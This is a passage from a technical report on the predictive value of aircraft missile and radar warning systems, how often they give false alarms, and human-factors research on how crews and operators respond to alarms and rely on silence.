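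Test ranges give a misleading PPV for the same reason. If testers fire 20 simulated missiles in 10 hours, the crew will hear about 19 true alarms and one false one, a PPV of 95 per cent. Cazares advises using the test to measure detections and false alarms, then calculating the PPV from a separate estimate of the base rate in service. Historical data and intelligence may support only a rough estimate, but a programme manager could still tell from it that most alarms will be false.

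An assumed rate of one missile launch every 500 hours may be too high for most flying. BAE Systems, which makes the Common Missile Warning System, says the system has saved dozens of aircraft in about 4 million flight hours in combat theatres. The number of launches was presumably higher than the number of aircraft saved. But even if there were 400 launches, or one every 10,000 hours, a system with a false alarm every 10 hours would give about a thousand false alarms for each true one.

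### What silence means

The NPV of a missile warner, like its *F*, depends on the unit in which the tester counts. Suppose the unit is an hour, and each launch and each false alarm in the example falls in a different hour. In the 10,000-hour case, 1,019 hours contain an alarm and 8,981 are silent. The system missed a missile in one of the silent hours, so the NPV is 99.99 per cent. In the 200-hour case, 161 hours are silent, again with one missed missile, so the NPV is 99.4 per cent.

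The remaining risk is more than 50 times higher over the valley, even though both percentages look reassuring. A launch occurs in one of every 161 silent hours there, compared with one in about 9,000 in the earlier case. Silence reduces the risk by a similar proportion in both cases, but the risk over the valley was higher to begin with, at one in ten for any hour compared with one in 500.

Counting in minutes would raise the NPV of the 200-hour case to 99.99 per cent without making anybody safer. A tester should therefore state the unit beside any NPV, or replace it with the rate of undetected launches, which is one per 10,000 flight hours in the first case and one per 200 in the second.

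A missile warner's silence is also evidence only that no missile is in the air now, not that nobody on the next hillside has a launcher. A crew that crosses the valley without a warning is still depending on the alarm to sound in time if someone fires.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is probably false may still be worth obeying. Let *p* be the probability of a threat, *c* the cost of a needless response, and *L* the loss that responding averts when the threat is real. Ignoring the alarm costs *pL* on average, and responding costs (1 − *p*)*c*. Responding is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

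*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

When an alarm sounds, *p* is the PPV. Suppose that a needless response loses 1 unit, through a few wasted flares and a moment's distraction, and that a response to a real missile averts a loss of 500 units. The crew should then respond whenever *p* exceeds 1/501, or 0.2 per cent. Even the alarm with a PPV of 2 per cent is well above this threshold. Over the 10,000 hours, a crew that always responds loses 1,000 units to false alarms and averts a loss of 9,500.

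Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the rule to Pauker and Kassirer. It defines the benefit as the difference in outcome between treating and not treating a patient who has the disease, and the harm as the difference between not treating and treating one who doesn't. *L* is likewise the difference the response makes when the threat is real, so it is smaller than the value of the aircraft and its crew. If they are worth 1,000 units, and the response cuts the chance of losing them from 70 to 20 per cent, *L* is about 500. If the missile is a newer type that ignores flares, *L* for releasing them could be close to zero, and no PPV would justify it.

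Weather forecasters write the rule differently. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies their version to Aesop's villagers. Six villagers run to the flock when the boy cries wolf, and each loses an hour's work worth $10, or $60 in total. A wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The boy should cry wolf if the probability of a wolf exceeds 60/600, or 10 per cent, so as many as nine in ten of his cries could be false and the policy would still be right. The paper divides by the whole $600 because the villagers lose their hour whether or not there is a wolf. The aircraft formula uses the net loss averted, which is $600 minus $60, or $540, and 60/(60 + 540) gives the same answer. An analyst who puts the net loss from one version into the other will set the threshold slightly wrong when *c* is small and badly wrong when it is large.

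The rule also applies during silence, when *p* is one minus the NPV. Suppose a second pilot who watches the hillsides would spot every missile that the system misses, in time to avert a loss of 500. Over the valley, an hour of watching is worthwhile if it displaces less than about 3 units of other work. In the 10,000-hour case, the limit is about 0.06 units. As Wiczorek and colleagues note, a rational operator would use only the PPV to decide about alarms and only the NPV to decide about silences.

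### What a needless response really costs

The cost of 1 unit applies only if the crew can replace the flares and responding exposes the aircraft to no other danger. Neither condition is safe to assume in combat.

Suppose a helicopter has enough flares left for one more response. It is over quiet country, where 2 per cent of alarms are true, but is about to spend an hour over the valley, where the chance of a launch is about one in ten. Keeping the flares is worth roughly 47 units, because there is a 9.5 per cent chance of a launch that the system will detect and the flares could help to defeat. Using them on a false alarm therefore loses 48 units, compared with 1 when the dispenser is full, and the probability that an alarm is true must be about 9 per cent, rather than 0.2 per cent, to justify a response. At 2 per cent, the crew should keep the flares, although with a full dispenser it should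 release them at once.

Over the valley itself, however, the crew should use the flares when an alarm sounds. The flares are still worth up to 47 units for the hour ahead, but nearly half of the alarms are true. A shortage of flares is a reason to ignore alarms mainly when the aircraft is heading somewhere more dangerous.

A hard turn may expose an aircraft to another threat, by taking a helicopter out from behind a ridge and into view of a gun, or by leaving a fighter low and slow in front of a second missile battery. If the turn carries a 1 per cent chance of losing an aircraft and crew worth 1,000 units, it adds 10 units to the cost of a needless response. This raises *c* to 11 and the required probability to 2.2 per cent, just above the PPV of the first case. In that case, releasing flares alone would still be worthwhile, but turning would not. After the tenfold cut in false alarms, both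 would be worthwhile.

A crew may also be able to cross-check an alarm. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives doctors two thresholds instead of one. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and order a test first between them. For a crew, the main drawback of a test is the time it takes. Suppose that a look outside always settles the matter but delays the response so much that it averts only 250 units of loss instead of 500. At a PPV of 2 per cent, if releasing flares itself causes a loss of 1 unit, the average net gain is about 8 units if the crew releases them immediately and about 5 if it looks first. If the response is the turn, which causes a loss of 11 units, responding immediately loses more than it gains, and looking first is the best choice.

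A radar warning usually leaves more time than a missile warning, so checking it is worthwhile over a wider range of probabilities. A second source of evidence can then be very effective, because it has to examine only the events that set off the first. In Cazares's example, a better scanner re-examines the 590 items that triggered an alarm, of which 15 per cent contain explosives, compared with 1 per cent of the items first scanned. It gives an alarm for 88 of the 90 bombs and only 25 of the 500 harmless items, which raises the PPV from 15 to 78 per cent and lowers overall detection from 90 to 88 per cent.

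To make these calculations, a crew must know the PPV, the state of its flares and the dangers ahead, and combine them within seconds. Getty and colleagues observed that operators often respond slowly, or not at all, to warnings with a low PPV. In the first case of the example, where the crew has flares to spare and no other threat is nearby, responding that way would be a mistake for about one alarm in 50, and the crew could not tell which one.

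## Predicting what crews do when the alarm sounds

A crew with flares to spare should respond even to an alarm that is true only one time in 50, because a needless response does little harm. Experiments suggest that many people would ignore it. In a laboratory, researchers can set the share of true alarms and count the responses, which nobody can do in combat. But most participants have been students at a computer, so the results are better evidence of what raises or lowers the response rate than of how often a trained crew would respond.

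### The first measurements

Later researchers usually trace the cry-wolf effect to Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite it for the finding that false alarms make people respond less, and for the idea that people accept a certain number of false alarms in a session before ignoring the warnings. If the number in a session matters as well as the proportion of alarms that are false, ten false alarms from one factory in an afternoon could do more harm than ten spread over a year.

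In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss (1993) measured how much false alarms reduce responses by interrupting 138 students' work on a computer task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students answered alarms in rough proportion to the share that were true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10 per cent answered either all the alarms or none. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, report the same percentages, apparently from the same students, so the thesis and the article count as one piece of evidence.

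Matching is less universal than the 90 per cent figure suggests. Manzey and colleagues summarise a later review in which Bliss compared several of his own experiments, with PPVs from 50 to 75 per cent. At most 12 per cent of participants followed an all-or-none strategy when they could check an alarm, but up to 52 per cent did when they could not.

Getty and colleagues measured how quickly participants responded to warnings, rather than how often. Participants also did a tracking task, with bonuses and penalties based on both tracking accuracy and response speed. They responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick at PPVs of 39 per cent and above, and slow at 25 per cent, the lowest value tested.

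Getty and colleagues found that at middle-to-low PPVs, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. The average doesn't show this split. If half of a crew's responses take one second and half take five, the average is three seconds, but half of the responses come too late against a missile that arrives in five. Testers should therefore report the share of responses that came in time as well as the average.

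Getty and colleagues judged their participants' strategies, including the slow responses, to be close to the best available under the experiment's bonuses and penalties. People can evidently adjust to the odds and the payoffs when both are clear, which is rare in a cockpit.

### Why responding in proportion is a poor rule

If 70 of every 100 alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false, a person who answers all 100 is right 70 times. A person who matches the odds by answering 70 and ignoring 30 is right only about 58 times, because about 49 of the answered alarms are true and about nine of the ignored ones are false.

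The same holds at any PPV. A person who answers a share *q* of the alarms, without knowing which are true, makes the right decision in this share of cases:

*q* × PPV + (1 − *q*) × (1 − PPV).

This is a straight line when plotted against *q*, so its highest point is always at one end. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the best policy is to answer every alarm when the PPV is above 50 per cent and none when it is below.

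For a crew the two errors do not cost the same. With *c* again as the cost of a needless response and *L* as the loss averted, the average gain per alarm is

*q* × (PPV × *L* − (1 − PPV) × *c*).

This is another straight line, so if the PPV is high enough to justify responding to one alarm, it justifies responding to every alarm of the same kind. A crew that matches the odds sets *q* equal to the PPV and gets only that fraction of the possible gain. With the earlier figures (a PPV of 2 per cent, *c* = 1 and *L* = 500), a crew gains 902 units by responding to every one of 100 alarms, but only about 18 by responding to two of them.

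Responding to some alarms and not others makes sense only if the crew has information that distinguishes them, such as whether the aircraft is over a defended valley or an area where threats are unlikely. For each kind of alarm, the crew should then either always respond or never respond, whichever is better.

People match the odds in other settings too. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people did so with money at stake, even when the outcomes had no pattern to exploit. Matchers scored lower on a test of whether people stop to question their first answer. However, many of them rated the better strategy, always choosing the likelier option, as superior after reading a description of it. This gives some hope for training, since people may accept a rule they didn't think of themselves once an instructor explains it. The cockpit rule is harder to accept because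 it requires the crew to act on the *less* likely possibility.

### Four experiments with and without a cross-check

Manzey and colleagues ran the most complete test of how responses change with the PPV. Their 256 student participants worked in a simulated chemical plant where about six containers a minute passed a control station. A red light flagged a container as probably faulty, and the participant could send it back for rework or let it pass. In all five groups, the alarm system caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. The proportion of containers that were faulty differed between groups, which produced PPVs of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent.

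Each participant practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the system's true figures. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the error was a miss or a false alarm. Participants also earned points by doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals, and their points were converted into money.

| Experiment | Participants | Time to check an alarm | Most common response at PPV 10% | At PPV 50% | At PPV 90% |
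|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | Ignore | Answer some, ignore others | Comply |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check | Check | Comply |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check | Check | Comply |
| 4 (extra task) | 60 | About 8 seconds | Ignore | Check | Comply |

In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. By the second half of the session, they answered only 16 per cent of alarms at a PPV of 10 per cent, and nearly all of them at 70 and 90 per cent. Individuals responded quite differently at the lower PPVs, although their average response rates resembled probability matching. Of the 35 participants with a PPV of 50 per cent or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all. Those who answered some and ignored others tended to answer more than probability matching would predict.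 At a PPV of 50 per cent, for instance, they answered 66 per cent.

Here, ignoring alarms produced the most correct decisions at PPVs below 50 per cent and left more time for arithmetic. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people who answered only some of the alarms did so as a compromise, because they were reluctant to do nothing when one appeared.

In the second experiment, participants could open a menu and look at a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was true. The check took about eight seconds, during which they could do no arithmetic. Ignored alarms almost disappeared. Even at a PPV of 10 per cent, where nine checks in ten confirmed that the alarm was false, most participants kept checking, and no participant ignored nine alarms in ten. As a result, participants with the least reliable alarms made the most accurate decisions. Decisions were right 98 per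 cent of the time at a PPV of 10 per cent, compared with 82 per cent at a PPV of 70 per cent, where participants more often complied without checking.

This checking took time away from the other task. Participants in the three groups with the lowest PPVs completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

The third experiment added a second reading to each check, lengthening it to about 14 seconds. Participants checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80 per cent of their alarms. The fourth experiment instead added a separate task, opening and closing valves in the right order. The cry-wolf effect then returned at the lowest PPV, 10 per cent, where participants ignored most alarms and three of the 12 ignored more than nine in ten. At 30 and 50 per cent participants still checked a good deal, and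 at 70 per cent most complied at once.

Participants in the experiments also treated equal risks differently. Complying with every alarm at a PPV of 90 per cent is wrong one time in ten, as is ignoring every alarm at a PPV of 10 per cent. Participants who could check the alarms accepted the first risk far more readily, although the penalties were equal. People may dislike missing a fault more than reacting to a false alarm, or they may find it easier to defend doing what the alarm indicated. This preference is encouraging for designers of threat warnings because it pushes people towards the safer error.

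### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control offers a rare chance to study the cry-wolf effect among professionals at work. Controllers have software that warns them when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 of these alerts from five US facilities and classed 47 per cent as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true alerts and no more likely to leave them unanswered, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often.

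The journal version of the study, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), has slightly different figures. Of 495 alerts, 45 per cent were false, and the rate ranged from 28 to 58 per cent between centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but not more of the true ones.

The most likely explanation is that controllers were already watching the traffic. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert came. They could check each alert against what they saw on the screen, so they could disregard a false one without disregarding them all. Some alerts appear only because the software has not registered that the controller has dealt with the conflict, and these give controllers little reason to distrust later alerts.

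More warning time also helps. In the system that Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Austria and Croatia share, the equivalent alert gives controllers 90 seconds' warning, long enough for them to check the situation several times.

The result also conflicts less with the laboratory findings than it seems to. Between 28 and 58 per cent of alerts at these centres were false, so the PPV was between 42 and 72 per cent. In the chemical plant, people who could check alarms with PPVs in that range mostly did so or complied. The study is therefore weak evidence about a system whose alarms are true one time in 50. It also compared only five facilities, which may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts.

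An unanswered alert is evidence of a cry-wolf effect only if the alert was true and the controller had not already acted, so a simple count of unanswered alerts would have been misleading. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts at the US facilities it examined, and that many alerts were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used the length of alerts and the frequency and timing of responses to estimate how many were nuisances. They estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at centres that handle cruising traffic.

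### False alarms with a known cause

One West African control centre had a much worse system. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) had three experienced controllers review all 315 conflict alerts it issued over 11 months. Only two were true, a PPV of 0.6 per cent, and no incident occurred.

The system combined position reports from radar with those that aircraft transmit themselves. When the two failed to line up, it treated one aircraft as two in the same place, which caused 258 of the false alerts. The other 55 involved two aircraft that were safely apart. Diack and colleagues trace many of these to controllers who closed the record of a departing aircraft before it had left their airspace.

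A controller can recognise such an alert quickly, because the screen shows two labels on one aircraft. The centre also had other, more accurate warnings of conflicts further ahead. Even so, 19 of the 26 controllers who answered a survey said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their awareness of the situation. Nineteen said they analysed each alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they suppressed the alerts because there were so many.

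The clean record is weak evidence that this was safe, because with only two true alerts in 11 months, the controllers had almost no opportunity to miss one. The seven who suppressed the alerts would also have suppressed a true one.

Drivers also seem to distinguish between errors they can explain and errors they can't. Song and Wolfe review simulator studies of collision warnings and conclude that a warning reduces compliance less when the driver can see a plausible reason for it, such as a car that brakes and then pulls away. They call this an "unnecessary" alarm, and it corresponds closely to a nuisance alarm in a cockpit.

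Their own experiments used warnings that the drivers could not excuse in that way. In the first, 46 young drivers watched short dashcam videos, each showing a real hazard, and indicated which side the hazard was on. They responded faster with a beep, whether it came half a second before the hazard began or a tenth of a second after. The earliest beeps cut response times by about 400 milliseconds. The drivers tolerated it when no beep sounded for some hazards.

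In the second experiment, half of the videos contained no hazard, and some of these had a beep. The warnings did not help a new group of 48 drivers, even when 80 per cent of the beeps were true. Song and Wolfe suspect that the number of false alarms was partly responsible. The drivers heard at least 20 in a session, whereas earlier simulator studies in which people kept complying had used eight or fewer.

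False alarms may not be the only reason. The drivers in the second experiment also knew that half of the videos were harmless, and they took an average of 1.67 seconds to respond, compared with 0.28 seconds for similarly timed warnings in the first. They also found more than 90 per cent of the hazards, so the beeps could add little. But in the chemical plant, most people complied with alarms at a PPV of 70 per cent when the red light was their only cue. People seem more willing to disregard a warning that duplicates what they can see.

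A known cause of false alarms should therefore do less harm if the crew can tell in time that it set off a particular alarm, and if a real threat would look different. A friendly warship's radar often meets these conditions, because its symbol stays on the bearing where the crew expects the ship, and a hostile radar elsewhere produces a separate symbol. A factory that sets off the missile warner does not, because a missile fired from beside it would produce the same alarm from the same direction. Knowing about the factory lowers the chance that the alarm is true, but perhaps not below the 0.2 per cent at which releasing flares stops being worthwhile.

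### What should change the effect in a cockpit

Which of these experiments best matches a cockpit depends on how much time the crew has. In the chemical plant experiment, the container waited for eight or 14 seconds while the participant checked it. A shoulder-fired missile may arrive in less than five seconds. A crew under missile attack is therefore more like the participants who could not check at all, many of whom ignored alarms with a low PPV.

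The urge to check an alarm could make matters worse by delaying the crew's response. Participants who were able to check did so for almost every doubtful alarm, and pilots who have learned to verify other warnings may do the same with this one. Testers who record only whether the crew released flares would miss this delay, so they also need to record when the crew released them.

A radar warning leaves more time, and the crew can often compare it with other displays or ask a wingman, so probably few crews will ignore alarms outright. But checking takes attention away from other tasks, as it did for the participants who completed about a fifth fewer orders once they could check. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) explains that even a quick look at an alarm disrupts a person's current task, because they have to find their place again afterwards.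 In Colcombe's experiments with a cockpit traffic display, alerts with more false alarms led to worse tracking and worse memory for other information.

A cross-check also has to be informative. The cross-check in the chemical plant was always right, and Manzey and colleagues leave open how accurate a check must be to have the same effect. A pilot who looks out at night and sees no missile has learned very little. If crews treat that look as proof of a false alarm, they will ignore true alarms.

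High workload should strengthen the cry-wolf effect when most alarms are false, as it did in the fourth experiment. Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Bliss and Dunn (2000) that found the same result. In Bliss's thesis, though, the difficulty of the main task made only a modest difference. When most alarms are true, high workload makes people more likely to comply, because they don't stop to check.

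In combat, workload and PPV (the share of alarms that are true) may rise together. A crew over a defended valley is busy, and perhaps half of its alarms are true. Whether the crew responds to the higher PPV depends on how fast its expectations change. In the chemical plant study, each participant had one fixed PPV, a long practice session and a table of the true figures. A helicopter crew may reach the valley with habits formed during hundreds of false alarms over quiet country. Briefing the crew that most alarms in the valley could be real would give it some of the information the students got from the table.

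The consequences of ignoring a true alarm should strongly counteract the cry-wolf effect. The students lost two points for either error, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have increased the number of ignored alarms. Aircrew could die, and the participants in Getty's experiment adapted well to the penalties they faced. But those participants experienced the penalties repeatedly, whereas a crew can ignore dozens of false alarms, saving flares and concentration each time, before the habit does any harm.

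Crews also get poor feedback. If they release flares and nothing hits them, they may never learn whether there was a missile. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to sort products by length with the help of an alarm system. When the system was better at the job than they were, with a PPV of 90 per cent, the students followed it less than they should have. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in the system and their joint performance with it. The nearest equivalent for aircrew is a debriefing that uses recorded sensor data to establish which alarms were true.

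### How urgent the alarm sounds

A warning can also fail because it doesn't sound urgent. In *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Missile Warning System Audio Warning*, Tran (2016) played reproductions of real cockpit tones to 23 listeners, seven of them former military pilots. Without being told what the sounds were, they rated the urgency of each from 0 to 100.

| Sound | Average rating |
|---|---|
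| AAR-47 missile warning, older installation | 59 |
| The same, at twice the pitch | 65 |
| The same, with a slight rapid warble | 78 |
| The same, with a strong rapid warble | 80 |
| Radar warning receiver, missile launch | 42 |
| AAR-47 missile warning, newer installation | 40 |

The tone that the aircraft's mission computer generates for the newer installation ranked last. Adding a warble to the older tone raised its urgency rating by about 20 points, so a designer could make a missile alarm sound much more urgent with a small change.

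The former pilots gave the launch tone 61 and the other listeners gave it 34, perhaps because some of the pilots had heard it in an aircraft. Yet only two of the seven pilots correctly identified any of the real warnings. Two others mistook a sound for something else, such as a low rotor speed warning, and three recognised nothing. With seven pilots these figures are only suggestive, but a crew that mistakes a missile alarm for a rotor warning will check the wrong instrument first.

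Tran measured how urgent the tones seemed to listeners who had nothing else to do, not how people responded to them. There is less evidence on behaviour. Bliss found that the urgency of an alarm had a significant but modest effect on how often and how fast his students responded. Colcombe found that audible alerts drew attention quickly to the problem, to the detriment of the other task. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, found that people kept responding to warnings that carried no information, and had particular trouble ignoring them when the warnings were built into the display people were judging.

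Crews are therefore likely to respond more often to a more compelling alarm, whether it is true or false. Making an alarm more compelling does not raise the proportion of alarms that are true (the PPV), and if the system is prone to false alarms, each one interrupts the crew more forcefully. An alarm that is too loud defeats its purpose because, as Tran notes, some pilots first look for a way to silence it and only then consider what it means.

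## Predicting what crews do while the system is silent

Even a warning system prone to false alarms is silent for nearly all of a flight, so how much a crew relies on that silence affects far more of its time than how it responds to alarms. Missed threats give crews an obvious reason to doubt the silence, but in several experiments false alarms also seemed to make people check during silence, even when the system never missed anything.

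### Why the two errors should have separate effects

Joachim Meyer, who separated compliance from reliance in papers published in 2001 and 2004, started from the rule that a rational operator judges alarms by the PPV and silences by the NPV. False alarms mainly lower the PPV, so they should weaken only compliance. Misses mainly lower the NPV, so they should weaken only reliance. Dixon and colleagues note that Meyer implied the two effects were independent but did not state it.

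In the invented helicopter fleet, the two values are nearly independent. Over 10,000 hours, the warning system missed one of 20 launches and gave 1,000 false alarms. Doubling the false alarms would roughly halve the PPV, from 1.9 to 0.9 per cent, but silence would be only slightly less safe, with one missed launch in 7,981 silent hours instead of 8,981. Raising the misses from one to five would make a silent hour five times as dangerous but lower the PPV only from 1.9 to 1.5 per cent.

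A crew that followed these numbers would behave as follows.

| | After many misses | After many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **While the system is silent** | Looks for threats itself, and does its other work less well | Carries on with its other work |
| **When an alarm sounds** | Responds at once | Responds late, or checks first |

False alarms can also harm a concurrent task without affecting reliance, because each alarm interrupts the task. To measure reliance, a researcher therefore has to look at performance on that task before any alarm sounds. In the air, interruptions should take up much less time than crews' habits while the system is silent. If a false alarm came every ten hours and took up a minute, the crew would lose one minute in 600. A pilot who spent an extra tenth of the time looking for missiles would lose an hour over the same ten hours.

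### Drone simulations and eye movements

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone along a route, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems for failures with the help of an automated alert. Among the less reliable alerts, participants handled system failures worse when the alert had more false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it had more misses. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

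The evidence for that conclusion was mixed. In their report with McCarley the same year, Dixon and colleagues say that false alarms in these simulations appeared to reduce reliance too, although the measures of the concurrent tasks were too insensitive to settle the question. The gauges also had green and red zones, so participants could check them with little effort.

Where a person looks is more direct evidence of reliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded the eye movements of 39 student pilots in a similar simulation. Each pilot faced ten equipment failures and was in one of four groups. One group had no alert, and another had a perfect one. The third had a false-alarm-prone alert, which gave three false alarms and missed one failure. The fourth had a miss-prone alert, which missed three failures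 and gave one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots which kind of error to expect, but not how often.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the target-search window, quiet periods | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Gaze on the gauges, quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Targets found, quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Time to first look at the gauges, busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
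| Failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The miss-prone group behaved much as Meyer's argument predicts. These pilots looked at the gauges three times as much as those with the perfect alert, and looked less at the window where targets appeared. They also found fewer targets, although that difference was only marginally significant. When an alert did sound, they turned to the gauges within about four seconds, as quickly as the pilots with the perfect alert.

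These pilots watched the gauges more than pilots who had no alert, but detected far fewer failures when they were busy. A crew that no longer trusts its missile warning system could likewise watch the hillsides closely and still see few launches, especially during a landing or an attack.

Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, almost as long as pilots without an alert took once a failure began. Wickens and colleagues estimate that the pilots then spent about seven more seconds checking whether the alert was true. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds, so many went undetected.

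These pilots also looked at the gauges during quiet periods about twice as much as pilots with the perfect alert. Wickens and colleagues suspect that false alarms had made the pilots distrust the system generally. But the pilots' alert also missed one failure in ten, so some checking was justified. Each pilot experienced only four errors, too few to separate the effect of the false alarms from that of the single miss.

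### When a lower threshold improved tracking

If misses hurt performance on concurrent tasks and false alarms don't, the low threshold that designers usually choose should help people with their other work. Wickens and Colcombe found this effect in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. They tested two thresholds for a traffic alert, each with a different group of 12 student pilots, who also used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target as a rough substitute for flying.

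At the lower threshold, which produced six fewer misses and six more false alarms, the pilots tracked better (average error 245, compared with 274). They were also much better at telling real conflicts from harmless passes (d′ 3.38, compared with 1.89), although the alert itself was hardly more sensitive. Wickens and Colcombe could explain only part of this improvement in telling conflicts from passes, on the grounds that pilots who respond later see more of the other aircraft's path before they decide.

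The lower threshold raised the predictive value of silence (NPV) from 71 to 82 per cent and reduced that of an alarm (PPV) only from 78 to 72 per cent, calculated from the counts of errors. The small fall in PPV makes the weak cry-wolf effect unsurprising. With the lower threshold, pilots responded about a second later in some conditions but not overall, and they complied more when the alert was a simple on-off one. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to systems with a very low PPV, which would include most missile warners.

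Relying on silence also has a drawback, because it should make people slow to notice a threat that the system misses. Colcombe found that pilots using the on-off alert at the lower threshold took 1.3 seconds longer to detect missed conflicts. Colcombe calls excessive reliance "complacency", and cites earlier work in which people handled the first miss worst, because nothing had yet given them a reason to look. Crews with a better missile warner may therefore be less prepared for a missile it fails to detect.

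Colcombe's eye-tracking data showed no difference between the two thresholds in how pilots divided their gaze. Overall, they spent 53 per cent of the time looking at the tracking task and 28 per cent looking at the traffic display. This makes the better tracking at the lower threshold harder to explain, because if fewer misses had freed the pilots from watching for traffic, they should have looked at the tracking task more. Colcombe suggests that the lower threshold freed mental effort rather than gaze. Different pilots used each threshold, so some of the difference in tracking may also have come from differences between the pilots.

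The abstract of Colcombe's dissertation states the opposite of these results, that more false alarms led to worse tracking and poorer memory. The tracking measurements contradict this claim, and the memory experiments cannot support it because they used only the false-alarm-prone alert, with no other threshold for comparison.

### A test with many more errors

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed a cleaner test. Their 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. At the start of each 30-second trial, a safe value and a permitted deviation, such as 5,500 and 800, appeared above the gauge. The student had to work out the safe range, read the needle against two scales and press a key if the value left the range.

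Each student did 20 practice trials and then 80 that counted, half of them with a failure. The screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student had been right. One group worked unaided, and the other three had an aid that announced failures in a synthesised voice and whose accuracy differed between groups.

- The perfect aid announced all 40 failures and nothing else.
- The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures, but also gave a false alarm on 32 of the 40 normal trials.
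- The miss-prone aid announced only eight of the 40 failures and gave no false alarms.

Both imperfect aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60 per cent. The false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of 56 per cent and an NPV of 100 per cent, while the miss-prone aid had a PPV of 100 per cent and an NPV of 56 per cent. The researchers told the students which way their aid erred, so students with the false-alarm-prone aid had no reason to check the gauge when the aid was silent, and students with the miss-prone aid had no reason to doubt an alarm.

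| | No aid | Perfect aid | Miss-prone aid | False-alarm-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time on true-alarm trials | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 0.41 s | 0.37 s | 1.69 s |
| Tracking error before any failure or alarm | 131 | 98 | 182 | 243 |
| Students' own sensitivity (d′) to failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.61 | 2.04 |

The text of the 2006 report gives a tracking error of 131 with the perfect aid and 98 without one, but it also says the perfect aid probably improved tracking. A higher number means worse tracking, and the table gives the two figures the other way round, so they are almost certainly swapped in the text. In either case, the false-alarm-prone group tracked worse than both of these groups.

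Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid answered its few alarms as quickly as students with the perfect one, and they agreed with every true alarm. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took four times as long to respond as those with the perfect aid, and longer than students who had no alarm. They still agreed with 93 per cent of true alarms, so the cry-wolf effect was mostly a delay in responding.

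Dixon and colleagues measured tracking only up to the moment of a failure or an alarm, so the alarm on that trial could not have disturbed it. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still tracked much worse than those with the perfect aid, even on trials with neither a failure nor an alarm. False alarms had apparently damaged reliance as well as compliance, contrary to the independence argument.

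False alarms had little visible effect on how often students agreed with the aid when it was correctly silent. Agreement was 92 per cent in the false-alarm-prone group, 93 per cent in the perfect-aid group and 82 per cent in the miss-prone group. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid seem to have checked the gauge more during silence but then reached the same answer. Each student had only eight silent trials, too few for much confidence in the comparison.

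The evidence for the report's conclusion is also stronger on the gauge task than on tracking. On the gauge task, the false-alarm-prone group was clearly slower and less accurate than the miss-prone group. The rates of agreement imply about 15 wrong answers in 80 trials for the false-alarm-prone group and about nine for the miss-prone group. On tracking, the difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms can harm a concurrent task, but not that they harm it more than misses do.

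### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

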